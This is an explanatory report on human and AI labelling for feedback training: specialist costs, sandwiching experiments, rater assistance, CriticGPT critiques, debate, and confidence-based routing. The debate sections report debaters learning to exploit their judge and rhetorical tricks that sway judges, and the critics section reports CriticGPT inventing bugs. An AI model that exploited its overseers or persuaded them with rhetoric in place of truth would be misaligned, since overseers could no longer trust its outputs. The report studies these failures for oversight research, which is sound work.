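Time per judgement affects cost even more than the hourly rate does. Specialists in GDPval took an average of 109 minutes to grade a task for the first time. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that this time costs $86 at each occupation's median wage, and note that specialists this experienced probably cost more.

As a rough comparison, suppose a crowd worker earns $16 an hour and spends three minutes on a pair of answers, while a specialist earns $110 an hour and spends 109 minutes. A second specialist reviews the first one's label by judging the same pair independently. If the two disagree, which the GDPval figure suggests will happen about 29% of the time, a third decides. A reviewed label therefore takes an average of 2.29 specialist judgements.

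| Kind of label | Working time | Hourly rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 3 minutes | $16 | $0.80 |
| One specialist | 109 minutes | $110 | $200 |
| Specialists, with review | 250 minutes | $110 | $458 |

The reviewed label costs about 570 times as much as the crowd label. The longer judgement accounts for a factor of 36, the higher hourly rate for about 7, and the review for 2.3. A crowd worker who spent the same 109 minutes on one judgement would cost only $29, but might still be unable to find the mistake.

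These amounts cover only the raters' pay. The developer also pays for recruitment, instructions, software and the platform's profit. Lambert gives around $500,000 as an example of a smaller data order. At these prices, that would buy about 1,100 reviewed labels or 625,000 crowd labels.

The price of a reviewed label varies widely with the task. If a chemist needs only ten minutes to check a short answer, the label costs about $42. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour and needs the full 109 minutes, it costs about $1,670. Specialists also grade faster when they have already seen the task.

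Review improves the label. If specialists are right 82% of the time and err independently, calling in a third judge when the first two disagree gives the right label about 92% of the time. This is as accurate as a majority vote of three, because the third verdict can change the result only when the first two differ, and it costs less than always asking three people. As with crowd workers, the gain shrinks if the specialists make the same mistakes.

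Judging a task costs less than doing it, but the saving may be too small for feedback training. The professionals in GDPval took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, at a cost of $361, and a single judgement took about 27% as long. At the same median wages, a reviewed label would cost $197, more than half the cost of having a professional do the task.

Each GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A general reviewer first checked that the task met the project's requirements, a reviewer from the occupation checked that it was realistic and possible to complete, and another specialist worked with the writer until it was good enough. The researchers required specialists to have at least four years' experience and to go through an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. They accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. A developer who needs new tasks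 as well as labels must also pay for this work.

### Supply and total spending

There is no general shortage of educated people willing to do this work. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a platform once best known for academic surveys. Dzieza links the supply to a weak job market. In August 2025, the careers site Handshake had over 16% fewer job postings than a year before, and 26% more applications per posting.

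Narrow fields can have few specialists to draw on. Humanity's Last Exam had about ten contributors per subject on average, and GDPval ensured a minimum of only five qualified professionals per occupation. In a pool that small, the second and third judges may have trained with the first or discussed the same problems with them, so their errors are less likely to be independent. One person's habits can also affect a large share of the labels. Higher hourly pay doesn't quickly increase the number of people who understand an obscure branch of topology.

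Payments by one supplier, Mercor, give a sense of total spending. In November 2025, it was paying its workers over $1.5 million a day, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*. By August 2026, it was paying 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. At that rate, it would pay them about $1.5 billion a year.

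That figure isn't an estimate of what AI developers spend on specialist labels. It is too low in that it leaves out Mercor's margin and all of its competitors, and too high in that it includes general labelling and other work. Many of the specialists write tasks, model answers and scoring criteria, and may never choose between two outputs.

### Deadlines and the quality of specialist labels

The accuracy figures from GDPval come from well-paid people who could spend over an hour on a comparison. Commercial projects can be much more hurried. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed described projects on which the demands grew while the time limits and pay fell. One, a retail specialist, had to write requests that a model would fail, and the time limit for each task dropped from eight hours to five and then to three and a half.

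The specialist broke the rules by turning off the monitoring software and asking Copilot and ChatGPT how to make the requests harder for those chatbots to answer. The specialist then used another chatbot, also against the rules, to check whether the result sounded AI-written and to help disguise it.

Work also arrives unpredictably. Almost Social quotes Dzieza's account of a project that announced new tasks at 7 p.m., after which workers swapped tips on how to stay awake. Dzieza's interviews don't show how common such conditions are or how many labeling errors they cause, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk. But a tired lawyer working against a timer is probably less accurate than one who has the afternoon free. A developer can measure the effect of the time limit by giving a sample of finished items to two groups of comparable specialists, one with the original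 limit and one without, and comparing how often each group's verdicts differ from the original ones.

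## AI assistance for ordinary raters

A developer who can't pay hundreds of dollars for every specialist label may instead try to help ordinary raters judge better. *Rater assistance* gives these raters AI-generated evidence, critiques or arguments to use while they judge an output.

An assisted rater should do better than both the same rater alone and the model alone. When the model already outperforms ordinary raters, a rater can improve on their unassisted performance just by copying the model's answers. Beating the model is harder, and if assisted raters can't do it, the developer could usually train on the model's own answers and save the raters' pay.

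### Cotra's sandwiching proposal

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used medical advice from OpenAI's GPT-3 as an example. The model's training text included a great deal about illness, but it tended to answer like a random internet user. Doctors could have trained it to give better advice, but Cotra wanted to know whether people without medical training could do the same, since future models may have more medical knowledge than any doctor available to check them.

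Cotra's test is called a *sandwiching experiment* because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out the steps:

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model is, or could be, in the intermediate range.
2. Non-specialists try to get reliable work out of the model by questioning, prompting or training it. They may not ask specialists for help or read what specialists have written on the subject.
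3. They stop when they are confident that the model is doing the task well.
4. Specialists then judge the result and compare it with what the model does under their own supervision.
5. The researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment.

Critics objected that human feedback rewards whatever looks good to the people giving it, so a project that judged its success by that feedback could produce impressive demonstrations without solving anything. One critic compared the problem to that of a business owner who knows no law and hires a lawyer to draft a contract. The lawyer doesn't know exactly what the owner wants, and an owner with legal training would usually get a better contract. People have had this problem for centuries without finding a good general solution.

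Cotra's design addresses the first part of the objection because specialists make the final check. If the non-specialists approve plausible but dangerous medical advice, the doctors will count it as a failure. Cotra agreed with the critics that specialists must stay out of the training entirely.

However, repeating the experiment can weaken this safeguard. Suppose a team tries 20 useless methods on 100 questions each, and raters answer 70% correctly on average with each one. The best of the 20 will typically score about 79% by luck. The team should therefore test its chosen method again on new questions. Bowman and colleagues eventually want to meet a stricter standard, with a method that works on the first attempt, before any specialist has seen the results.

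The design also works only where the specialists' verdict deserves to be final, which rules out many moral questions.

### Chatting with the model

Bowman and colleagues tried a very simple form of assistance at Anthropic in 2022, letting people chat with a model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. Others came from QuALITY, the reading test that Wen and colleagues later used. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, too little to read the story, so even capable readers were poor judges of the answers. The researchers used an existing answer key in place of specialists.

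| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for the best human performance | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On both MMLU and QuALITY, people using the model beat its best score on its own by about ten percentage points. On MMLU, they found it useful to ask for individual facts before asking for an answer, and to reset the chat and ask about each option separately. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them. The quotations gave them evidence they could check, which tends to help raters more than an answer alone.

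The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and four people per test. The researchers had hired five people for each test but dropped one from each who had outscored the model alone, with 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, because the design required people who were weaker than the model. Dropping them also made it harder to see cases in which assistance fails to help. Participants learned the right answer after every question, which raters seldom do, but their accuracy hardly rose from the first half of the work to the second.

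Assistance also made people overconfident. When the four assisted participants' combined vote on MMLU reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. A developer who kept only the most confident labels would still train on many wrong ones.

### Answering what they knew and deferring on the rest

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) suggested a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That would raise the score even if nobody spotted a mistake in the model's reasoning.

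A rough calculation shows how far this strategy could go. Suppose a person knows a share k of the answers, and the model is right with probability m whether or not the person knows the answer. Then

accuracy together = k + (1 − k)m.

Unassisted people scored about 57% on MMLU, as would someone who knew 43% of the answers on a four-option test and guessed the rest. The model also scored 57%. For these two scores the formula gives 76%, almost exactly what people and the model achieved together. On QuALITY it gives 72%, about five points less than they achieved, so checking quotations may have raised accuracy.

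The close match on MMLU may be partly a coincidence. People and models tend to know the same easy answers, which would make the strategy less effective than the formula suggests, but good questioning could have offset this.

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of the strategy in the chat records. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and the gap was larger in a second set of records. On QuALITY there was no such difference. The MMLU pattern fits the idea that people did best when they knew the answer or quickly deferred. But people also spend longer on hard questions, so the pattern doesn't prove that the questioning was useless.

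If the explanation is right, the benefit will shrink as models improve. Once a model can correctly answer every question a rater can, the rater who answers those questions and defers to the model on the rest will be exactly as accurate as the model alone.

### Questions that participants could not answer themselves

Recchia and colleagues then ran a study with questions that few participants could answer from their own knowledge. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, guessing first and then questioning an OpenAI model. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and the researchers had arranged for its initial answer to be right on three of the four.

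Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it. They would have scored 75% by accepting the model's initial answer every time.

Each participant saw one wrong answer from the model, for a total of 192. Participants ended up right in 72 of those cases, or 38%. In 20 of the 72, the model switched to the right answer during the chat. In 40, participants noticed that the model contradicted itself, pieced the right answer together from its replies, or both. But their overall accuracy of 71% means that they also got roughly 100 questions wrong where the model's initial answer was right, which is more than the 72 they got right where it was wrong.

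Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both options. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They were more accurate than the others when the model's initial answer was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. They also trusted the model less. Talking to it multiplied the odds they gave its answer by about three on average, compared with five for the others.

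That caution helps when the model is wrong, and it seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly when the model was right. But it made the participants' stated probabilities less accurate overall, because strongly trusting a model improves those probabilities when the model is right three times in four.

Some of the questioning strategies that succeeded may not work on newer models. Participants often found mistakes by getting the model to contradict itself, but a model that is consistently wrong won't do so.

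### Web research after seeing the answer

In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects over several weeks. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4.

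The lists didn't help. Freelancers who had one were right 73% of the time, and those without one 74%. Specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-specialist in a useful direction, so a better list might have helped.

Doing the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned an extra $15 for nearly every correct answer. A wrong answer to a legal question usually contains several true statements about the law, and a reader who confirms those may come to trust the conclusion as well, which adds confirmation bias to automation bias.

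Ten other people researched the same questions without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen GPT-4's answers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and two others did very badly. But labels from unassisted people may be more valuable than equally accurate labels from people who have read the model's answer. If the unassisted people's mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4's, they would catch 73% of its wrong answers. The actual share would probably be lower, because questions that mislead a model often mislead people too.

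A developer could therefore have raters do their research before they see the model's answer. The freelancers had recorded only a first guess before they saw it. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams did worse when an AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had tried the problem.

### Critiques of code

Instead of questioning a model, a rater can read a *critique*, a list of problems that a model has found in an output. Training a model to write critiques brings back the original difficulty, because somebody has to judge whether the problems are real. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI avoided this difficulty by having contractors insert known problems into the outputs.

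To train CriticGPT, a code critic based on GPT-4, researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. The instructions asked for bugs that an existing AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could much more easily tell a good critique from one that only sounded impressive. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

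Other contractors reviewed code without help, spending a median of about 50 minutes on each piece. CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred AI-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

These contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, so they were not ordinary raters in the usual sense. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors fell behind mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software library. A critic can help even a trained person with both problems.

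CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, far more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. When contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it, they often deleted comments and less often added any. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than critiques by people alone.

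That job gets harder as the model under review improves. Suppose a critic reports a problem in 80% of programs with a bug and 20% of those without one.

| Programs with a bug, out of 100 | Real problems reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 14 |
| 5 | 4 | 19 |

A rater who believes every report will be right more often than not if 30 programs are faulty, but will reject almost five good programs for every bad one if only five are faulty. Ordinary raters will have trouble dismissing the false alarms, because doing so takes some of the knowledge they lack.

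McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, most of which wasn't code. They picked answers that one rater had called flawless but in which the critic found a problem. In 24% of these cases, contractors who read the critique agreed that the problem was substantial. When a second rater reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique, they gave only 6% a similarly low rating. The comparison is somewhat biased in the critic's favor because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and persuasive but mistaken critiques could also have lowered some ratings. Still, it suggests that a critic can help raters find flawed answers that would otherwise stay in the data rated as flawless.

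The researchers did not test whether models trained on the improved labels write better code. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but add new, consistent ones, which a reward model would learn.

### Debate and consultancy

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a wrong answer when the opponent points it out, not find it unaided. The method depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones.

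Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer. Usually they assign the model the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes it will score 50%. That makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. In *open consultancy*, the model argues for the answer it would normally give. If that answer is right 75% of the time, the same judge will score 75%. As of 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges had done better with another method than with open consultancy from a leading model.

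Early results with debate were mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates did not help judges answer questions about a long story. A later experiment found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Hiding a text makes judges less informed than the debaters, whereas an ordinary rater assessing a chemistry answer can see all of it but doesn't understand it.

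Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life, rather than hiding information from judges. They wrote pairs of true and false claims about these subjects. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, with three turns each and at most 100 words per turn. Each judge saw only one debate and chose a claim before and after it.

| What judges did | Right before | Right after |
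|---|---|---|
| Read a debate and judged alone | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate and then judged a related pair of claims | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Heard a consultant and judged alone | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate and combined their verdicts in a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the first and last rows are statistically significant (p = 0.028 for both). The gain on related claims could easily be due to chance.

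Debate helped, but the judges in the first row were still wrong in more than 40% of cases. They also had more room to improve, because they started at 41% accuracy, ten points below the consultancy group. Random guessing would have raised their accuracy to 50%. The paper also used AI models as judges, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time before it read any debate. For questions like these, a developer would have got much better labels from GPT-5.2 than from the human judges.

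That doesn't settle whether debate is useful, because debate is meant for questions on which nobody can simply trust a model's answer. Its success there depends partly on how easily rhetoric sways the judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical device: extra length, needless jargon, faulty logic or an attempt to shape the judge's first impression. The researchers gave these devices sometimes to the side accusing the culprit and sometimes to the one accusing an innocent suspect.

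The devices moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study was too small to show that any single device worked. Liu and colleagues had kept only debates in which the device swayed at least one AI judge and pushed none the other way, so typical uses may have less effect. But training debaters to win would similarly select for whatever sways judges. If both sides learned the same tricks, the effects might partly cancel out. The experiment couldn't show this because only one side used them at a time.

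Researchers are moving from using debate to help judges to using it to train models. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which debate training with a weaker AI judge improved models' mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, models trained through debate exploited the judge less than models given ordinary training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate as a way to label answers for training and summarises an earlier comparison of four oversight games. Debate worked best of the four when the gap in ability between overseer and model was the same, but every method worked less well as the model grew stronger.

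### Steering a model through small decisions

Critiques and debates help a person judge finished work, but Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, involve the person before the model does the work. They tested this on requirements documents for websites, which describe what a site should do.

The user starts with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site. The model splits the job into a tree of smaller topics, from the site's core functions to its visual design. On each topic, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". The model then summarises the answers and revises the remaining topics to fit them. At the end, it writes the document.

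The researchers scored each document by the share of requirements it met. They took the requirements from a target document based on a real website.

| Model writing the document | No questions to the user | Open-ended conversation | Small decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline figure of 54% is the relative improvement in Gemini's score with small decisions over its score with open-ended conversation. With Claude, small decisions beat asking no questions by only about two percentage points. Open-ended conversation did worse than asking none for two of the three models, so the form of the questions seems to matter more than whether the model asks any.

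The results in the table come from 37 cases in which one AI model played the user and another graded the document. The simulated user had the target document and so a definite set of wishes, but real customers often don't know what they want until they see it. The researchers also hired one non-specialist for ten cases, and the scores again rose as that person answered more questions.

Zhou and colleagues then trained the questioning model to get fewer "don't care" answers from simulated users. The documents improved slightly, from 52.7% to 53.6%, and reached 55.9% when the reward also included a check against the target document. "Don't care" answers are easy to collect from real users, who need no expertise to give them, but a model could also avoid them by asking entertaining questions instead of important ones.

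The method suits decisions on which the user is the authority. Someone who wants a recipe site can say whether visitors should be able to post comments. The same person may well answer "don't know" when asked how the site should store passwords, and someone with training will still have to check the model's choice.

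## Dividing the work between AI raters, ordinary raters and specialists

AI assistance rarely makes an ordinary rater more accurate than the model alone. But a model that is more accurate than people on average can still be less accurate on some items. If a developer can find those items in advance, people can judge them and an *AI rater* (a model that judges outputs in place of a person) can judge the rest. *Routing* means deciding which kind of rater judges each item.

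### Routing by confidence

The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested routing on a fact-checking task. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from replies that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three people trained in fact-checking set the gold label for each sentence by majority vote.

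The AI rater, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence, and on average about 33 were correctly formatted. Its judgement was the most common verdict among the correctly formatted attempts, and its confidence was the share of them that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 attempts gave the verdict "accurate" and 13 gave "inaccurate", the judgement would be "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

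The researchers also had 475 people from Prolific judge the sentences without AI help. A single person was right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6% and the AI rater 87.7%. (The paper's appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is still below the AI rater.)

The routing rule was simple. If the AI rater's confidence was above 0.62, its verdict stood. If not, the people's vote replaced it.

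| Sentences | Number | AI rater right | People's vote right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | about 1,513 (92.4%) | not used |
| Confidence 0.62 or lower | 280 | about 169 (60.5%) | about 200 (71.3%) |

Together, the AI rater's 1,513 correct verdicts and the people's 200 make 1,713 out of 1,918, or 89.3%. More generally,

gain from routing = share of items sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − AI rater's accuracy on them).

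The gain here is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. It is small but statistically significant (p = 0.012), and people had to judge only 15% of the sentences.

Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.62 using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI rater alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

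### Evidence without a verdict

Helping people with the 280 hard sentences looked risky, because the AI rater was less accurate on them than the people it would be helping. Jain and colleagues divided raters from the same pool into ten groups, averaging 72 people each, and spread those who had taken part in the first experiment evenly across them. One group worked alone and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's output. These are the results for single raters in three of the groups:

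| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI rater was right | Where the AI rater was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% (calculated from the rest of the row) |

Raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI rater was right and much worse when it was wrong. The second effect is *over-reliance*, which means following an AI's verdict in cases where the rater would have done better alone. Adding the confidence score did not eliminate it, and raters also over-relied on verdicts shown with a confidence score but no reasoning. Over-reliance on the reasoning and verdicts was about as strong when raters were offered a bonus equal to their hourly rate for reaching 80% accuracy.

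Evidence alone helped when the AI rater was right and did no harm when it was wrong. An AI rater can find a useful quotation but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a person who sees only the quotation may draw the right one. Unselected search results and a debate format with one case for each verdict made no difference, but raters in the debate group had to read twice as much text as those with the next longest format.

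The evidence for over-reliance is strong (p < 0.001 for the full reasoning and verdicts), but the overall benefit of showing evidence is less certain. Its p-value was 0.023, and a strict correction for comparing nine formats with the same unassisted group would raise that to about 0.2.

Next, the researchers collected enough evidence-assisted ratings to take majority votes. The votes were right on 84.5% of the hard sentences, which raised accuracy on the whole set from 89.3% to 91.3%. However, people from earlier rounds could take part again, so some of the rise may come from practice.

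A later round supports that suspicion. Single raters working alone now scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. Routing with their votes gave 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence, so the benefit of assistance had almost disappeared. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, now made them worse on the hard sentences (70.0% against 74.1%). A developer who adopts an assistant because it helped less practised raters should therefore test it again after a few weeks.

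### Why the hard sentences suited people

Routing by confidence worked in this study because the AI rater was less accurate when it was less confident, and because people made different mistakes. The AI rater's accuracy was 27 points lower on the 280 hard sentences than on the full set, while the accuracy of the people's vote was only nine points lower. If the vote's accuracy had also been 27 points lower, it would have been right on about 53% of the hard sentences, and sending those sentences to people would have lowered overall accuracy.

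A model's confidence does not always match its accuracy, particularly when the model states it as a number. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had an OpenAI model use short descriptions to predict how 500 weighted dice would fall. The model's average stated confidence was 90.9 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 0.4 when the model was told only that the dice were weighted, although its predictions were about equally wrong in both cases.

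A model's confidence can also become less predictive of its agreement with people as it chooses among more candidate answers, according to simulations in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026). Narrowing the choice to the best three first restored much of the link. Confidence was nearly useless on prose without a reference answer in *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), where every AI judge tested performed close to chance but was still confident.

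A developer who passes doubtful items to a second, stronger AI rater may still need people to check them, because AI raters tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two cheap judging models with larger language models on 5,003 human-labelled judgements. When the cheap model Jev was most confident and wrong, the larger models gave the same answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this figure would have been about 50%.

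As a result, passing Jev's doubtful items to those models raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the best possible thresholds, though it saved a lot of money. Some of the shared apparent mistakes may be cases where the human raters followed an unwritten convention, such as scoring generously. But a label from a second AI rater is clearly a much less independent check than one from a person.

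### When a specialist is worth the price

DeepMind's raters could look up the facts they needed. On a question in organic chemistry, ordinary raters may do no better on the items the AI rater is unsure of than the AI rater does, and the developer has to consider paying a specialist. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the general rule that asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in error, measured in the same units as the fee, exceeds the fee. For labels that are either right or wrong, a developer should pay for a specialist when

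(specialist's accuracy − accuracy of the alternative) × value of a correct label > extra cost.

Both accuracies must be for items of the kind in question, because overall averages hide the differences that make routing useful.

In an invented case, an AI label costs almost nothing, a vote of five ordinary raters costs $4, and a specialist's label, which takes ten minutes, costs $18. The table gives the accuracy of each and the best choice for three possible dollar values of a correct label.

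| AI rater's confidence | AI rater | Five ordinary raters | Specialist | Best at $50 | Best at $100 | Best at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 70% | 90% | Ordinary raters | Specialist | Specialist |
| Medium | 80% | 75% | 90% | AI rater | AI rater | Specialist |
| High | 97% | 80% | 95% | AI rater | AI rater | AI rater |

In the top row, the ordinary raters' vote is ten points more accurate than the AI rater. If a correct label is worth $100, those ten points are worth $10 and cost $4. The specialist adds another 20 points, worth $20, for an extra $14. If a correct label is worth only $50, the specialist's 20 points are worth $10, which is less than they cost. In the bottom row, a specialist's label would be less accurate than the AI rater's free one.

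The value of a correct label is hard to estimate. Correcting a random error is worth little more than the price of the extra labels that would make up for it. Correcting a mistake that the AI rater makes on every similar item is worth far more, because the reward model will learn that mistake. Correcting an error that could injure somebody, such as a wrong dose, is also worth far more.

In Hartmann's pronoun study, crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples and the linguistics students cost $68.75. The crowd workers were 68.5% accurate and the students 80.8%, so the students produced about 12 more correct labels per 100 for an extra $27.77, or $2.26 for each additional correct label. The crowd was still cheaper per 100 correct labels, at about $60 against $85, but this measure ignores the harm that wrong labels do in training.

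Screening changed the comparison because Hartmann had to pay all the crowd workers, including those whose answers were unusable. The crowd's real price was therefore $93.33 per 100 usable examples. The students were cheaper than that and, as far as a sample of seven can show, no less accurate.

The rule should also account for how a developer uses the specialist's answer. A reviewer who always scores one point too low is inaccurate, but the developer can add the point back, and Montreuil and colleagues show that an expert whose errors are predictable may be worth paying for after such a correction. According to *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026), giving experts the same information can correct one's mistake but add little to another's prediction, so the best plan is to choose the expert and the information together. The DeepMind raters are a simple example,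 because they stopped needing evidence once they had practised.

Estimating these accuracies also costs money, because the usual way of training a router needs an answer from every expert on every training item. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a method that reached the same accuracy with under 40% of those answers.

### Setting the thresholds

A developer who doesn't know the value of a correct label can set a limit on errors instead. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HyPAC*, use two thresholds to divide items among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a human expert. The least uncertain items go to the fast model and the most uncertain to the expert. The method sets the thresholds in four steps:

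1. Run both models on a set of trial items and record how uncertain the system is about each.
2. Buy expert labels for a random sample of those items.
3. For each possible pair of thresholds, estimate the error rate from the sample and add a safety margin for chance.
4. Among the pairs whose error rate stays within the limit even with the margin, choose the cheapest.

The margin shrinks as the sample grows. Suppose the limit is 5% and the estimated error rate is 3%. The thresholds pass with 1,000 expert labels, where a 95% margin is about 0.9 points, but fail with 100 labels, where it is about 2.8 points.

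On a set of mathematics problems, this procedure cost 78.5% less than using experts for everything, while keeping errors under 5%. Zeng and colleagues also found that uncertainty measured from the model's internal probabilities was more reliable than the uncertainty it stated in words. Their guarantee assumes that new items resemble the trial items and that the expert is always right. Near the top of the intermediate range, specialists are often wrong when they disagree with the model, so the guarantee covers agreement with experts but not correctness.

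### Choosing which preference pairs people label

A reward model can help to find preference labels that may be wrong. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) has an AI model label every pair, trains a reward model on these labels, and then looks at the reward gap between the answer labelled as better and the one labelled as worse. A small or negative gap means that the label doesn't fit the pattern of the others, so it is more likely to be wrong.

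People label some of the suspicious pairs, and the method reverses the labels that conflict most strongly with the pattern. The next reward model trains on the human labels, which count several times over, and on the AI labels that fit the pattern best. The cycle then repeats.

On Anthropic's preference data, this raised the reward model's accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling only 6% of the pairs. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs barely helped. A model trained on the resulting labels also did slightly better than one trained entirely on human labels. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge, it won 58.1% of comparisons with their shared starting model, while the model trained on human labels won 55.7%.

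"Accuracy" here means agreement with the original human labels, which in the Anthropic data came from crowd workers. When a model outperforms ordinary raters but not specialists, the same procedure could replace the model's correct verdicts with ordinary raters' mistakes. Correcting the model on technical subjects would require specialists to label the suspicious pairs.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, choose pairs in a way that depends less on the reward model's confidence. They test the reward model on pairs that people have carefully checked, then search a large pool for similar pairs. They retrieve up to eight for each pair the model got wrong, even if it was confident, and one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. AI models then label the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

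In a test of one round of this process, filtering the data with AI labels alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, and filtering it with human labels raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, while labels from people who also had written guidelines, search engines and AI tools raised it by 3.2. The AI labellers may simply have been weak, as the researchers acknowledge. Current ones would probably do better.

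These methods collect a human label when the model is uncertain. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) similarly selects pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, because they are the most ambiguous. But a near-tie can mean either that the model doesn't know the subject or that people disagree about the answers. A specialist's label helps in the first case, though in the second another specialist may well prefer the other answer.

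Lail separated the uncertainty caused by an AI judge's lack of knowledge from its other uncertainty, using about 3,100 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. For the same number of new labels, picking the items with the most uncertainty of the first kind removed 83% more error than picking those with the most total uncertainty. Picking the items with the fewest existing labels was much simpler and did almost as well. A developer with little statistical help could therefore start with the subjects on which it has the fewest specialist labels.

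### Random audits of confident verdicts

Routing by confidence can't catch the mistakes an AI rater makes confidently. In the DeepMind study, the AI rater made about 236 mistakes, and about 125 of them were on sentences that the routing rule never sent to people. After people with evidence assistance had judged the sentences the AI rater was less confident about, these confident mistakes made up about three-quarters of the remaining errors.

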